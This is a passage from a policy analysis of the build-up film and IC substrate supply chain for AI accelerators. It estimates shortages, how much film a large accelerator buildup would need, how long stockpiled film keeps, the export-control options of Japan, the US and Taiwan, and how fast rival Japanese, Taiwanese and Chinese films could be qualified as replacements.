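Samsung Electro-Mechanics is the best evidence against the claim. It already sells ABF substrates to three companies that design accelerators, although TrendForce doesn't say which chips they are for. Nvidia's networking chips also use ABF substrates, so the orders don't prove that Samsung makes substrates for Nvidia's largest GPUs. Shinko is another possible counterexample because Katagiri's talk showed a substrate with nine build-up layers on each side, but this is weaker evidence than Samsung's sales because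 it is only a design shown in a talk.

MarketPublishers' *Global ABF Substrates for Server & HPC Market Growth 2026-2032* lists seven makers of server substrates: Ibiden, Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB, Shinko, Kinsus, AT&S and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. It describes these substrates as more than four times the size of PC substrates, with over 20 layers. A board four times the size of a PC substrate can still be much smaller than the 10,000 mm² boards in the Meritz figures, so this list doesn't show which companies make boards that large either.

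The claim is probably too strong. Ibiden leads, Unimicron follows, and at least one other company sells to the designers of AI chips. Judging the rest would require yields by company and board size, which manufacturers guard closely. A government planning a cut-off should assume that all seven could make usable accelerator substrates if a buyer paid enough and tolerated waste. Cutting off substrates would therefore require Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Austria to take part, while cutting off film would require only Japan.

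### Glass cloth, chemicals and machines

The core of a large substrate needs glass cloth that expands very little when heated, usually T-glass. One Japanese company, Nittobo, makes about 90 percent of the world's T-glass, according to TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026). This market is nearly as concentrated as the one for film. Nittobo also makes 60 to 70 percent of NER-glass, another high-end grade in demand for AI hardware. TrendForce expects no new capacity from the company before mid-2027.

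Glass cloth was scarce throughout 2026. Wang's *IC substrate shortage to persist in 2026* reports that Taiwanese substrate makers had expected T-glass supply to fall 10 to 20 percent short of demand that year. ABF substrates have taken most of the supply, according to a Goldman Sachs report cited in Wccftech's *A Key Component For Smartphone SoCs Now Faces Prolonged "Double-Digit Percentage Shortage"*, whose title refers to what remains for phone makers. AI companies can outbid phone makers for the cloth, so the shortage probably reduces the supply of accelerator substrates by less than the overall figure implies.

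Laminate makers soak glass cloth in resin and press it between sheets of copper foil to make core material. Two Japanese companies, Resonac and Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, are among the leaders. Foil supply matters little for the rest of the substrate because substrate makers plate the copper in the build-up layers from a chemical bath.

Factories also depend on the suppliers of the plating chemicals for those baths, which include the Atotech business of MKS, an American company, and Uyemura of Japan. A factory uses up the chemicals continually, so an embargo would affect it as soon as its stocks ran down. But several firms in different countries sell them, and no single government controls the supply.

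Refusing to sell machines takes effect more slowly, since a factory that already owns them can keep running. Supply is most concentrated for the vacuum presses that apply the film, where DIGITIMES puts Eternal Precision Mechanics' market share at 95 percent. Buyers can get laser drills from Mitsubishi Electric and Via Mechanics in Japan or from an American unit of MKS. Suppliers of exposure tools, which print the wiring pattern, include Ushio of Japan and Orbotech of Israel.

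Film and tool makers also develop new processes together. In 2024 Ajinomoto Fine-Techno, Mitsubishi Electric, the University of Tokyo and the laser company Spectronix drilled holes 3 µm wide in build-up film, compared with 40 µm in existing substrates (Mitsubishi Electric, *DUV レーザーで半導体基板に世界最小の穴あけ加工を実現*, 2024). A competing film maker in an embargoed state would have to find such partners at home.

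*Unimicron's Japan Supply Race* (2026), AsiaAI.FYI's summary of a Taiwanese news report, says that Unimicron's new chairman, Sam J. Hsieh, described shortages of substrates and the materials used to make them. The company was trying to secure glass cloth and equipment from Japan, where many suppliers are small specialists. Limited supplies of these inputs can constrain expansion even for a leading substrate maker with money and willing sellers.

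### How large is the shortage?

Forecasters agree that demand for ABF substrates exceeds supply. Counterpoint Research estimates a 20 percent shortage because no entirely new factories will open before 2027. *Global ABF substrate gap widens amid AI packaging demand* (Lin, 2026) reports industry estimates that the gap will widen by 2030. A single figure for all ABF substrates could hide a much larger shortage of the large ones that accelerators need.

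Forecasts of when the shortage will end have moved later. Wccftech's *MSG Maker, Ajinomoto, To Raise Prices By 30%* cites a Taiwanese report that it would last until the end of 2027. Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, forecasts that it will last through 2028. In a note excerpted on an investors' site in July 2026, Goldman Sachs expects supply to stay tight for at least another 18 to 24 months, with few additions to capacity before the second half of 2027.

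Goldman Sachs also expects sales of the main AI substrates to grow by 66 percent a year from 2025 to 2028, reaching about 4.6 times their 2025 level. Ibiden, the largest supplier, plans to multiply its AI capacity by about 2.5 over a roughly similar period. These figures make a continued shortage plausible, though they are not directly comparable because sales also rise when boards become more complex or expensive.

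Judging by prices, buyers without contracts are suffering most. Taiwanese makers planned to raise substrate prices by 5 to 10 percent in the second half of 2026, according to Wccftech, while spot prices, for immediate purchase, rose by more than 30 percent. A withdrawing state that had lost its supply contracts would be buying on the spot market, probably through intermediaries who would charge still more. It could afford the price but would have more trouble finding enough substrates.

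### What is holding back production?

Most substrate factories are busy, which suggests that glass cloth is not the only limit on output. If it were, the factories would stand partly idle while they waited for cores. The Goldman Sachs note describes the industry as close to full utilisation, and Wccftech reports that Taiwanese makers are at full capacity. In the first half of 2026, Samsung Electro-Mechanics used 89 percent of its substrate capacity and LG Innotek used 94 percent. The Korean figures include substrates for phones, where a lack of glass may explain some of the unused capacity.

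Factory capacity and glass cloth therefore both seem to limit production in 2026, and factory capacity seems to be the longer-lasting problem. Nittobo's new capacity could relieve the glass shortage from mid-2027, but forecasters still expect a shortage of substrates in 2028. Large customers also seem to expect one, since they have locked in capacity through 2028 and want suppliers to plan further expansion after that. The Taiwanese circuit board association adds that larger boards take longer to make and that new glass suppliers must first pass qualification, problems that would remain even with unlimited money.

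Equipment supply is harder to judge because published estimates cover substrates and glass but not presses or drills. Unimicron's complaints show that slow delivery of machines is delaying some expansion. Any shortage of machines would appear as a shortage of factory capacity a year or two later.

Film is the least likely limit on supply. Digital Today reports that in June 2026 Nakamura said Ajinomoto could meet demand until 2030 on its current outlook, but was less certain about later years. He thought substrate capacity was the likelier bottleneck. Ajinomoto sells the film, so he has a reason to reassure customers who might otherwise look for another one, but the company's results support him. In the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Masataka Kaji, its head of investor relations, says sales of functional materials, the division that includes ABF, were 50 percent higher in April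 to June 2026 than a year earlier. Part of that growth came from a shift to more expensive grades, but a company short of film would have struggled to grow that much.

Suppose AI servers used a third of all build-up film in 2026, an illustrative share. If that use grew 2.5 times by fiscal 2028, in line with the planned growth in Ibiden's AI capacity, total demand for film would rise by half even if all other use stayed flat. That would absorb all of Ajinomoto's planned 50 percent expansion before 2030, and boards with more layers would need still more film. Ajinomoto could probably cope by adding shifts, but it would have less spare capacity by the end of the decade.

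The only reported rationing is a cut in deliveries to Chinese customers. In *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*, James (2026) links the cut to China's restrictions on rare earth exports, so scarcity doesn't explain it either.

Film is more profitable than substrates, even though substrates are scarcer. Ajinomoto's margin on electronic materials is above 50 percent, while the packaging divisions of Samsung Electro-Mechanics and LG Innotek each earned about 11 percent in the first half of 2026. Ajinomoto earns more because, unlike the substrate makers, it has almost no competitors.

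### Did Ajinomoto raise its prices by 30 percent?

A large increase in the price of film would be a reason to doubt that it is plentiful. In March 2026 the activist investor Palliser published a plan for Ajinomoto that described the company as the AI infrastructure monopolist slowest to profit from its position. Soon afterwards, DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%* reported that Ajinomoto had told substrate makers to expect a 30 percent increase from the third quarter. Taiwanese makers confirmed receiving official notice.

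Ajinomoto's executives have described their policy differently. In June Nakamura argued against raising the price of ABF merely because other materials had become more expensive. He said the film contains no copper foil or glass fibre, so those costs affect it less, and that opportunistic increases could damage relations with customers. He left some room for higher prices if the film became more advanced. Some solvents were also getting more expensive, and suppliers could pass on the cost.

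Kaji was more direct on 6 August, when the price increase should have been in force. Asked by an analyst whether price changes had contributed to the film's higher margin, he replied that there was "no necessity for us to try to increase the prices" and attributed the improvement mainly to sales of higher-value film. But in the same answer, he said both volume and pricing had contributed to sales growth.

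Both accounts could be partly true. Ajinomoto may have raised prices for certain grades or customers while leaving most contracts alone, and a customer that moves to a better film pays more even if no list price changes. Ajinomoto's financial results don't help much to settle the question. Quartr's *Ajinomoto Q2 2027 earnings summary* shows group profit up 25 percent in the six months to September, slightly less than the first quarter's 27 percent growth, but food makes up so much of the business that the total could easily hide a rise in film prices. A general increase of 30 percent looks doubtful after Kaji's statement, but given the Taiwanese confirmations, DIGITIMES's report probably had some basis.

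Substrate makers could absorb the 30 percent increase in film prices. Film accounts for less than a tenth of the price of a typical substrate, so the increase would add under 3 percent to the substrate's cost. Nakamura warned that charging too much could encourage customers to develop technologies that avoid ABF. A refusal to sell would give them a much stronger reason to try.

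## How much film would a buildup need, and could a cut-off keep it out?

Refusing to sell film to the withdrawing state delays its buildup only once it runs short of film. How soon that happens depends on how many accelerators it wants to build. A hundred thousand need very little film, while ten million need more than China's factories use in a year.

### Film for one million accelerators

Suppose the state wants one million accelerators, each on a substrate of 10,000 mm². The Meritz panel, 515 mm on a side, holds 20 such boards. If 70 percent of them work, a panel gives 14 good boards and the state needs about 71,000 panels. Every layer of film covers the whole panel, which is 0.265 m², and a board with nine build-up layers on each face needs 18 layers. The film required is

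A = (N × n × a) / (p × Y) = (1,000,000 × 18 × 0.265) / (20 × 0.70) ≈ 340,000 m²

where N is the number of accelerators, n the number of film layers, a the area of the panel, p the number of boards per panel and Y the yield. This comes to 34 hectares of film, or about a third of a square metre per accelerator.

The yield and the layer count are assumptions. A yield of 70 percent falls between the 83 and 58 percent of the two illustrative factories discussed earlier. Eighteen layers is Ajinomoto's own figure for a substrate used in high-performance computing, against six for a PC, according to QYResearch's *ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film)*, a market research listing. Other assumptions give these results for one million accelerators:

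| Board area (mm²) | Film layers | Yield | Panels | Film (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18 | 70% | 71,000 | 340,000 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 50% | 100,000 | 480,000 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 30% | 167,000 | 800,000 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 70% | 71,000 | 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 70% | 71,000 | 420,000 |
| 5,000 | 14 | 87% | 32,000 | 120,000 |

Yield has the largest effect on how much film a buildup needs. A beginner with a 30 percent yield uses more than twice as much film per good board as a factory with a 70 percent yield. Catching a bad board early saves no film, because the board shares its panel with 19 others and the factory has to finish the panel anyway. A government could tolerate this waste under open trade, but it couldn't replace the wasted film under a cut-off.

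The last row assumes 36 boards per panel and the same fault density as the first row, so the yield rises to 87 percent. Halving the board's area cuts film use per accelerator by almost two-thirds. The smaller accelerator would probably do less work, but two million of them would still need about 30 percent less film than one million large ones. A state short of film therefore has a reason to design smaller packages.

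Trimming should add little, since film makers supply rolls to fit the panel. Taiyo Ink's *Zaristo 125G* (2016), the data sheet for a rival build-up film, lists widths of up to 516 mm. The cluster's server processors and network chips add more, because their substrates contain film too. If they need a quarter as much film as the accelerators, an illustrative share, the total rises to about 425,000 m². A state could avoid some of this extra demand by reusing servers it already has.

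### How much film do the world and China use?

Estimates of the world's film output by area are poor. PolicyRisk's *Ajinomoto Fine-Techno*, an unsourced entry in an online database, gives a capacity of about 10 million m² a year. QYResearch estimates the film market at $514 million in 2024. If Ajinomoto had sold 10 million m² that year, the average price would have been about $50 per square metre.

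Demand from PCs gives a rough lower limit on world film use. The Meritz panel holds 270 boards of 830 mm², so a PC board with six layers of film uses about 0.006 m² at a yield of 95 percent. At roughly 250 million PCs a year, their processors alone would use about 1.5 million m². Servers, network chips and accelerators also use film, so a world total below 2.5 million m² is unlikely.

Factories in mainland China buy 13.91 percent of the film, by QYResearch's estimate. This fits with MarketPublishers' *Global ABF Substrate (FC-BGA) Market Growth 2024-2030*, which gives China about 15 percent of the world's production of ABF substrates. If China's share of the area is the same, the needs of one million accelerators compare with its normal use as follows:

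| World output (m² a year) | Used in mainland China (m² a year) | Share needed for one million accelerators | Months of normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,390,000 | 24% | 3 |
| 5 million | 700,000 | 49% | 6 |
| 2.5 million | 350,000 | 98% | 12 |

China's true share of the area could be higher if its factories tend to buy cheaper grades.

On any of these estimates, one million accelerators would need no more film than China's factories already use in a year. Ten million would need as much as those factories use in two and a half to ten years. Cutting off film would therefore be much more effective against a very large buildup than against a single cluster. Even so, a cluster of a million accelerators would be enormous, drawing a gigawatt before cooling if each accelerator used one kilowatt.

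The cost of film would hardly limit the state. China's share of the 2024 film market was about $72 million, so enough film for a million accelerators would cost between $17 million and $70 million at average prices. Low-loss grades presumably cost more, but film is a tiny part of an accelerator's cost.

### Diverting film from other chips

What these shares imply depends on whether the cut-off is total. If Japan stops all shipments, the Chinese state can allocate only the film already in the country's freezers and whatever Chinese companies make. James puts China's self-sufficiency in this film below 5 percent. If Japan instead exempts film for civilian products, shipments continue and the state can move some of that film from PCs to accelerators.

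An exemption would largely defeat the purpose of a cut-off. The reason to grant one is that a total ban would also hit PC makers and the foreign companies that own substrate plants in the state. With world output at 5 million m², a state that lost 30 percent of its supply, the size of the reported 2026 cut, would still receive about 490,000 m² a year, enough for a million accelerators with 150,000 m² left over for other uses.

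Diverting film to accelerators would hurt civilian production, but a determined government could tolerate that. One large accelerator uses as much film as about 55 PC boards, so making a million accelerators would displace about 55 million PC boards. The state could import finished PC processors to make up the difference, unless the cut-off covered those too.

Much of the diverted film would be the wrong grade, which is a harder problem. The gap in signal loss between the grades in Ajinomoto Fine-Techno's brochure is tolerable on short lines at 5.8 GHz, but accelerators use higher frequencies. At 28 GHz, the main frequency in a link that carries 112 gigabits per second on one pair of wires, GX92 would absorb about 61 percent of a signal's power over 5 cm and GL about 21 percent, assuming each film's loss factor is the same as at 5.8 GHz.

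An accelerator made with the older film could still work. The heaviest traffic, between processor and memory, runs through the interposer, not the film. The film carries the links to other accelerators, and designers could run those links more slowly or shorten the lines. Training on a large cluster would be slower, because the accelerators constantly exchange results, but it would still be possible.

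Thermal expansion may rule out more film than signal loss does. GX92 expands about twice as much as GL, which could make a large board warp too far, so it would suit smaller boards. GX-T31 expands almost as little as GL. It loses more of the signal, but a state could probably still build usable large boards from it. With either film, engineers would have to redesign the wiring and repeat the reliability tests.

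The closest match is film meant for servers and network switches, which also carry fast signals. QYResearch divides the market at a loss factor of 0.01, which puts GZ41 and GL on the low-loss side. Suppose a third of China's film were low-loss, again an illustrative share. If world output were 10 million m², the state would have to divert 73 percent of its low-loss film to make a million accelerators. If output were 5 million m², all of its low-loss film would be enough for only 680,000. The new cluster's switches and server processors would also need some of that film.

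### How long do film and finished boards keep?

Film spoils because it slowly cures before it is used. Gotro (2018), in *Polymers in Electronic Packaging*, explains that the manufacturer mixes the hardener into the resin at the start, so a finished roll contains everything it needs to cure. Manufacturers choose a chemistry that reacts quickly only at high temperatures, typically 180 to 190°C, but the reaction never quite stops at lower ones. Film that has cured too far will not flow properly in the laminator.

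Taiyo Ink gives its film a tentative life of 365 days from production if stored in the dark below −15°C. A roll needs more than four hours to thaw, and the factory must use it within 48 hours at room temperature. Ajinomoto's grades have different recipes and may have a longer or shorter life, but they use the same kind of one-part resin.

These limits also give a rough idea of how much colder storage might help. The one-year limit is about 180 times as long as the 48-hour limit. If both reflect the same curing reaction, the reaction slows about fourfold for every 10°C of cooling, and film at −25°C would keep for about four years. This estimate extrapolates from two conservative limits, and film can fail in other ways, such as by cracking or absorbing moisture. Still, suppliers set shelf lives to guarantee quality, and using a roll a few months past its date may only lower the yield.

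A state could hold a large reserve of film despite its one-year life. A factory that always uses its oldest film first can keep several months' supply in the freezer indefinitely without throwing any away. In the extreme case, a state could hold nearly a year's normal use, enough for about one million accelerators if world output were 2.5 million m² and about four million if it were 10 million m². The state would then need enough factory capacity to turn the film into boards before it expired.

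Storage would not be much of an obstacle. With a resin layer 40 µm thick and the two protective plastic sheets used on Taiyo Ink's rolls, 340,000 m² of film fills about 32 cubic metres. Allowing for packing and weight, two or three refrigerated shipping containers would hold enough film for a million accelerators.

Ordinary stocks are smaller, since freezers cost money and film loses value as it ages. If China's substrate makers held, say, two months' supply when the cut-off began, they could make between 170,000 and 680,000 large accelerator boards, depending on world output. This assumes that they held the right grades and stopped making other boards. Factories that have been through a shortage or a trade dispute have good reason to hold more than two months' supply.

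Chinese buyers could stock up only if Ajinomoto had film to sell. Its chief executive has said that supply is ample, but industry sources told Song in August 2026 that the film lines had run at almost full capacity in the second quarter and that Ajinomoto had decided to prioritize AI and other high-specification products because film was short. If the sources are right, Ajinomoto rationed film that year beyond the reported cut to China. Both accounts could be true if the lines were full only on their existing shifts. In a tight market, Ajinomoto would struggle to fill a sudden jump in Chinese orders and would easily notice it.

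Finished substrates keep longer than film because their resin has already cured. Their contacts can tarnish and the resin absorbs water, but the gold finish and sealed packaging slow this down, and an assembler can bake the water out before soldering. However, a finished substrate fits only one chip design, while film can go into any. A state that turned its film into substrates before leaving would commit itself to an accelerator it had already designed, and any later change to the chip's contacts would make the stock useless.

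### Export controls on film, substrates and machines

Neither build-up film nor the bare substrate appears to have a separate entry on the main export control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, covers some chipmaking materials, such as advanced photoresists. Its members, including Russia, decide by consensus, so a new entry aimed at an AI buildup could take years or fail. In recent years the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have therefore controlled chipmaking equipment through their national laws.

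American controls on AI hardware focus on finished products. Ansari explains that the entries for advanced chips (3A090 and 4A090) base licence requirements on performance thresholds. A bare board performs no calculations, so it has no performance to measure. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, notably ASML's lithography machines, but substrate factories use different machines, including presses and laser drills. A government that wanted to stop sales of those machines would probably have to list them separately.

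Japan matters most, because QYResearch estimates that 98.66 percent of film is produced there. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the government add goods to a list of exports that need a licence. At the end of March 2023, the government announced a plan to add 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the controls took effect about four months later, in late July. By the estimates above, China could import enough film for a million accelerators in less time than that, if world output is 10 million m² and all the film is of a suitable grade.

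The government has faster options. Japan's economy ministry can use its "catch-all" rules to require a licence for unlisted goods, but the rules are meant for items that could help to make weapons, so officials would have to show that the accelerators had a military use. They could also ask Ajinomoto to stop. A request has no legal force, but Ajinomoto is a single Japanese company with a reputation to protect, and it could act within days.

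The US government can act just as fast, though it has less legal power over the film. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of export controls on AI models, describes a recent US government letter that required a licence before one company could transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Such letters rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods that come from the United States, contain enough American content or result directly from certain American technology. A film that a Japanese company invented and makes in Japan may meet none of these tests. The US government has a stronger claim over MKS's drills and plating chemicals, and over the American chip designers that buy many of the substrates.

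Cutting off finished boards would involve more governments. Taiwan has a list of strategic goods and a separate list of restricted buyers. It added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the second list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies already need permission to export to either. The other supplier governments would have to issue their own orders, in Austria's case under European Union rules. None of these steps is legally difficult, but the cut-off would begin only once all the governments had acted.

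A treaty could set the rules for a cut-off in advance. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) already lists restricting material inputs, such as silicon wafers, as a way to limit chip production. Adding film and substrates would be a small step. If the presumed denial that Koopmanschap and Barten describe for chip transfers also covered film and substrates from the day a state gave notice of withdrawal, the suppliers would not lose months drafting new rules. If trade stayed open during a 12-month notice period, the state could spend the whole year stockpiling film in freezers.

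### How tight would a cut-off have to be?

Suppose Japan stops all direct sales to China and other countries keep buying as before. If world output is 10 million m² a year, those countries buy about 8.6 million m². If 4 percent of that reached China, it would be enough for a million large accelerators a year. The share needed rises to 8 percent if world output is 5 million m², and to 16 percent if it is 2.5 million m². The cut-off would therefore have to be very tight to stop a buildup of a million accelerators a year, but the same amount of film would supply only a tenth of a buildup of ten million.

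Export controls are weakest after a product has been sold. Ansari notes that they assume governments can check how a buyer uses a product and detect diversion through third countries, but don't enable them to do either. Most film leaves Japan for legitimate factories. Taiwan takes 42 percent of the total, South Korea 11 percent and Southeast Asia 6 percent, according to QYResearch. Japan would need each of these buyers to promise not to resell the film, and their governments to enforce the promise.

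Inspectors could compare the film a factory buys with the boards it ships, since each design uses a known amount. This would reveal large gaps, but changes in yield would hide small ones. A factory whose yield falls from 73 to 70 percent uses 4 percent more film for the same number of boards, and yields change by more than that whenever a factory starts a new product.

Ajinomoto's position would help enforce a cut-off more than inspections would. The company knows its customers well enough to judge how much film each should need, so it would notice an unexplained rise in orders and could ration any buyer it distrusted. Resale would also be expensive, because film is such a small part of a substrate's price. A substrate maker that resold a dollar's worth of film it could not replace would lose more than ten dollars in substrate sales. A government might well pay enough to cover that loss.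 At 20 times the average price, film for a million accelerators would cost about $350 million to $1.4 billion, which a state spending tens of billions on its buildup could afford. The government would still have to find companies willing to risk losing their only supplier.

Finished boards are easier to control than film. A substrate maker works from the chip designer's layout, so it can see what kind of processor the board is for. An order for a million boards of 10,000 mm², from an unfamiliar customer and for an unfamiliar chip, would be hard to mistake for an order for laptop parts. The few companies able to fill it would also have to let down customers who have long-term contracts.

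The government could also get film from substrate plants inside the state, whoever owns them. This includes film delivered legally before the cut-off and, if suppliers exempt foreign-owned plants, film delivered to those plants afterwards. A cut-off meant to limit accelerator production would have to include these plants, despite the losses to their owners.

Japan would also have to expect retaliation. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China began demanding cash deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit thin films on chips. China described the measure as a response to dumping, though relations had been poor since Japan's prime minister suggested in November 2025 that Japanese forces might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. China had also restricted exports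 of dual-use goods to Japanese firms. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure gas that chipmakers need, so the deposits raise costs for China's own fabs. A government willing to accept those costs in an ordinary trade dispute would probably go further if a cut-off threatened its AI programme. Japan would bear most of the cost of that retaliation unless the other treaty members agreed beforehand to share it.

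## How fast could another film replace Ajinomoto's?

Companies in Japan, Taiwan and China already make films meant to replace ABF, so a withdrawing state would not start from nothing. At least one rival film is already in commercial use, whereas nobody has matched ASML's EUV machines. Li (2026) therefore probably overstates the difficulty in *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film* by counting ABF among the materials that can be as hard to replace as lithography machines. The slow part is showing that a new film works in a large 18-layer board before mounting expensive dies on it.

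### Who else makes build-up film?

Ajinomoto has 96.4 percent of the market, according to GII. Japan accounts for 98.7 percent of production. If the two figures are comparable, other Japanese companies make about 2.2 percent of the world's film, and companies in Taiwan and mainland China together make about 1.3 percent.

| Maker | Film and what it is compared with | Known customers | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
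| Sekisui Chemical (Japan) | Low-loss films for FC-BGA substrates; no Ajinomoto grade named | Large substrate makers in Japan and Taiwan, unnamed | Commercial use, small share |
| WaferChem (Taiwan) | Taiwan Build-up Film; ABF in general | None named | Small volume |
| Huazheng New Material (China) | CBF; ABF in general | Chinese substrate makers, unnamed | Trials for computing chips, small orders for phone parts |
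| Shengyi Technology (China) | Build-up film; ABF in general | None named | Samples or small volume |

None of these comparisons specifies an Ajinomoto grade. A film that matches GX92, an older grade, could still lose too much signal or expand too much for a large accelerator board, so "comparable to ABF" isn't enough to show that a film would work in one.

Sekisui has the strongest evidence that its film is in use. The company says that its films run on existing semi-additive lines, that major substrate makers in Japan and Taiwan have adopted them, and that packaging companies have assembled chips on the resulting boards. It is also working on lower-loss films for network switches that carry 224 gigabits per second on each link. In *VIEWPOINT 2026*, Inoue (2026), a Sekisui sales manager, writes that several new build-up films for AI servers and chiplet packages are about to go on sale. These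 statements come from the seller and don't include customers' names or volumes, but Sekisui does have a small market share, which fits the claim that some products use its film.

Sekisui would be little help to a withdrawing state, because the Japanese government could stop its exports too. Japan's order should cover build-up film in general, because a ban on "ABF", or a private request to Ajinomoto, would leave Sekisui and Taiyo Ink free to sell. Taiwan would have to apply a similar rule to WaferChem.

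Huazheng, a laminate maker in Hangzhou, is the best-documented Chinese candidate. It began developing its film, CBF (Creative Build-up Film), with a Shenzhen research institute in 2022. According to Huazheng's annual report for 2022, quoted in the broker's note *CBF 材料阶段性突破，CCL 周期修复可期* (2023), CBF had entered trials with substrate makers, packaging companies and chip customers.

Two years later the film for computing chips was still in trials at China's main substrate makers, according to Huazheng's *2024 年年度报告* (2025). The company had won small orders only for some versions of CBF-RCC, a related product that comes attached to copper foil and is used in phone mainboards and the tiny motors that focus phone cameras. Huazheng had also built a separate research centre and production line for the film.

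Yang, Yuan and Yang of the broker Shenwan Hongyuan are more optimistic in *护航国产算力，锐利涨价品种* (2026). They write that the Hangzhou plant can now deliver volume orders, which doesn't mean it has any, but they also cite the company's mid-2025 report, in which the film for computing chips was still in trials. The output figures in Huazheng's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026) cover laminates, heat-conducting materials and composites, but not CBF.

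Huazheng's latest filing, a July share prospectus titled *2026 年度向特定对象发行 A 股股票募集说明书* (2026), still describes CBF as a material under development. Huazheng hopes to raise up to 1.2 billion yuan (about $170 million), of which 1 billion would pay for a laminate factory and the rest for working capital. A company raising money during a substrate shortage would have strong reason to announce volume orders for AI chips if it had any.

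Shengyi is a less documented but possibly stronger candidate. It is China's largest laminate maker, with 6.5 times Huazheng's revenue in 2025. Yang and colleagues list it among several Chinese companies that are trying to enter the film market or making small amounts, including Wuhan Sanxuan, Guangdong EPS, Tianhe Defense and Shenzhen Newfield. GII adds Lotus Holdings.

TrendForce's *China's Chip Material Suppliers Challenge Japanese Dominance* (2026) relays a Chinese report that Shengyi's M9-grade laminate, a product related to build-up film, has been certified for Nvidia's GB300 and Rubin platforms. M9 laminates typically have a loss factor below 0.001, less than a quarter of the figure for Ajinomoto's GL film. Low-loss resin is therefore within Chinese companies' reach. But a build-up film has to work without the glass cloth that keeps a laminate flat and limits its expansion, and it must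 also flow into narrow gaps and drill cleanly.

Existing Chinese output could replace little of Ajinomoto's film. If domestic makers meet 5 percent of Chinese demand, the upper limit James gives, they produce between 17,000 and 70,000 m² a year. At a 70 percent yield, that would supply 50,000 to 200,000 large accelerators, if all of the film were good enough.

### What is hard to copy?

A competitor can learn much of the recipe from a roll of ABF. Burning off the resin leaves the silica, which a chemist can weigh and examine under a microscope. Spectroscopy identifies the main resin and hardener, and Ajinomoto's patents describe many possible mixtures. Patents hinder an ordinary competitor, but a state that has just left a treaty could ignore them.

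The analysis is less useful for working out how to give the mixture the right properties. More silica reduces expansion but thickens the resin, so it may no longer fill the gaps between copper lines. Finer particles allow smaller holes but also thicken the resin, because it has more surface to wet. Manufacturers coat the particles with other chemicals so that they disperse evenly and bond to the resin. Each change can also affect the film's shelf life, adhesion to copper and reaction to the cleaning baths.

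Some ingredients may come from abroad. Huazheng says it is working with suppliers on Chinese replacements for key raw materials in its packaging products. A cut-off that also covered fine silica and special hardeners would slow any film maker that had not finished replacing them.

The film is easy to coat quickly. A line that coats a strip half a metre wide at five metres a minute, an illustrative speed, makes 150 m² an hour. Running continuously, it could coat the 340,000 m² needed for a million accelerators in a little over three months. But coating the film evenly is hard, and a thickness error of only 3 µm on a 30 µm film, or 10 percent, changes the impedance of a 50-ohm line by roughly 6 to 8 percent.

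Defects are harder to control than thickness. The better of the two illustrative substrate factories discussed earlier loses 1 percent of its 10,000 mm² boards at each layer, which is about one fatal fault per square metre from all causes. If a new film adds one more fatal fault per square metre, such as a lump of half-cured resin or a clump of silica, the yield of an 18-layer board falls from 83 to 70 percent. With five extra faults, it falls to 34 percent.

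This problem is harder to detect in small products, because one extra fault per square metre would ruin only about 0.5 percent of six-layer PC boards with an area of 830 mm². Huazheng's orders for phone parts are therefore weak evidence that its film would work in accelerators. Laboratory samples are even weaker evidence, since 94 percent of A4-sized sheets would contain none of these faults. A film maker needs to run about 100 m² of film to measure such a low fault rate with reasonable precision.

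The last obstacle is that each substrate maker has spent years adjusting its presses, ovens, lasers and chemical baths to ABF, and many of these settings depend on one another. If a new film cures slightly less in the first oven, for example, the permanganate bath will cut deeper pits, and the final etch will take longer to remove copper from them. Engineers have to find new settings that work at every step. The film maker can help by imitating ABF closely, but it can't do this work alone.

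### Qualification, step by step

Qualification begins in the film maker's laboratory, where technicians cure samples and measure their thermal expansion, glass transition temperature, dielectric constant, dielectric loss, water absorption and adhesion to copper. These tests take days or weeks and cheaply rule out most bad recipes.

A substrate maker then runs the film through its production line. It checks whether the film fills gaps without trapping air, whether the laser leaves clean holes, and whether copper fills them. Engineers adjust the settings after each run. They can learn a good deal from one or two layers, without waiting for a whole board.

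The next step is to build complete test substrates. These usually contain long chains of microvias, so that one bad joint changes the resistance of the whole chain. Making a 9-2-9 substrate takes about six weeks if the core and finishing add two weeks to the build-up stage. The substrate maker heats and cools some of the bare substrates, and keeps others in hot, damp air with a voltage between neighbouring lines to see whether copper creeps across the resin.

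An assembler mounts dies on the boards that pass. It can use blank or faulty dies at first, because it is checking whether the solder joins properly and how much the package warps. The film may fail at this step even if it passed every earlier test.

Reliability tests on the assembled packages come next. JEDEC, the microelectronics industry's standards body, defines the usual ones:

| Test | Typical conditions | Time | What it can reveal |
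|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditioning | Baking, damp storage, then three passes through a soldering oven | About 9 days | Layers that separate when absorbed water turns to steam |
| Temperature cycling | −55 to 125°C, 700 to 1,000 cycles | 2 to 3 weeks at two cycles an hour | Cracks in resin, microvias and solder |
| High-temperature storage | 150°C for 1,000 hours | 6 weeks | Ageing of the resin and weakening joints |
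| Humidity with voltage | 85°C and 85 percent humidity for 1,000 hours | 6 weeks | Corrosion and leakage between lines |
| Accelerated humidity | 130°C and 85 percent humidity for 96 hours | 4 days | Similar faults to the slower humidity test |

Preconditioning comes first because it imitates the storage and soldering that happen before a package is used. The other tests can then run at the same time on different packages, so the full set takes about seven weeks. Companies usually test packages from three production batches to check that the results are consistent.

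The chip designer makes the final decision. It tries the film in a real product, measures signals at full speed and runs finished accelerators in servers. If it approves, the substrate maker starts with small orders and increases them as long as its yield holds up. A later change to the film's recipe or factory may require the customer to repeat some of the tests.

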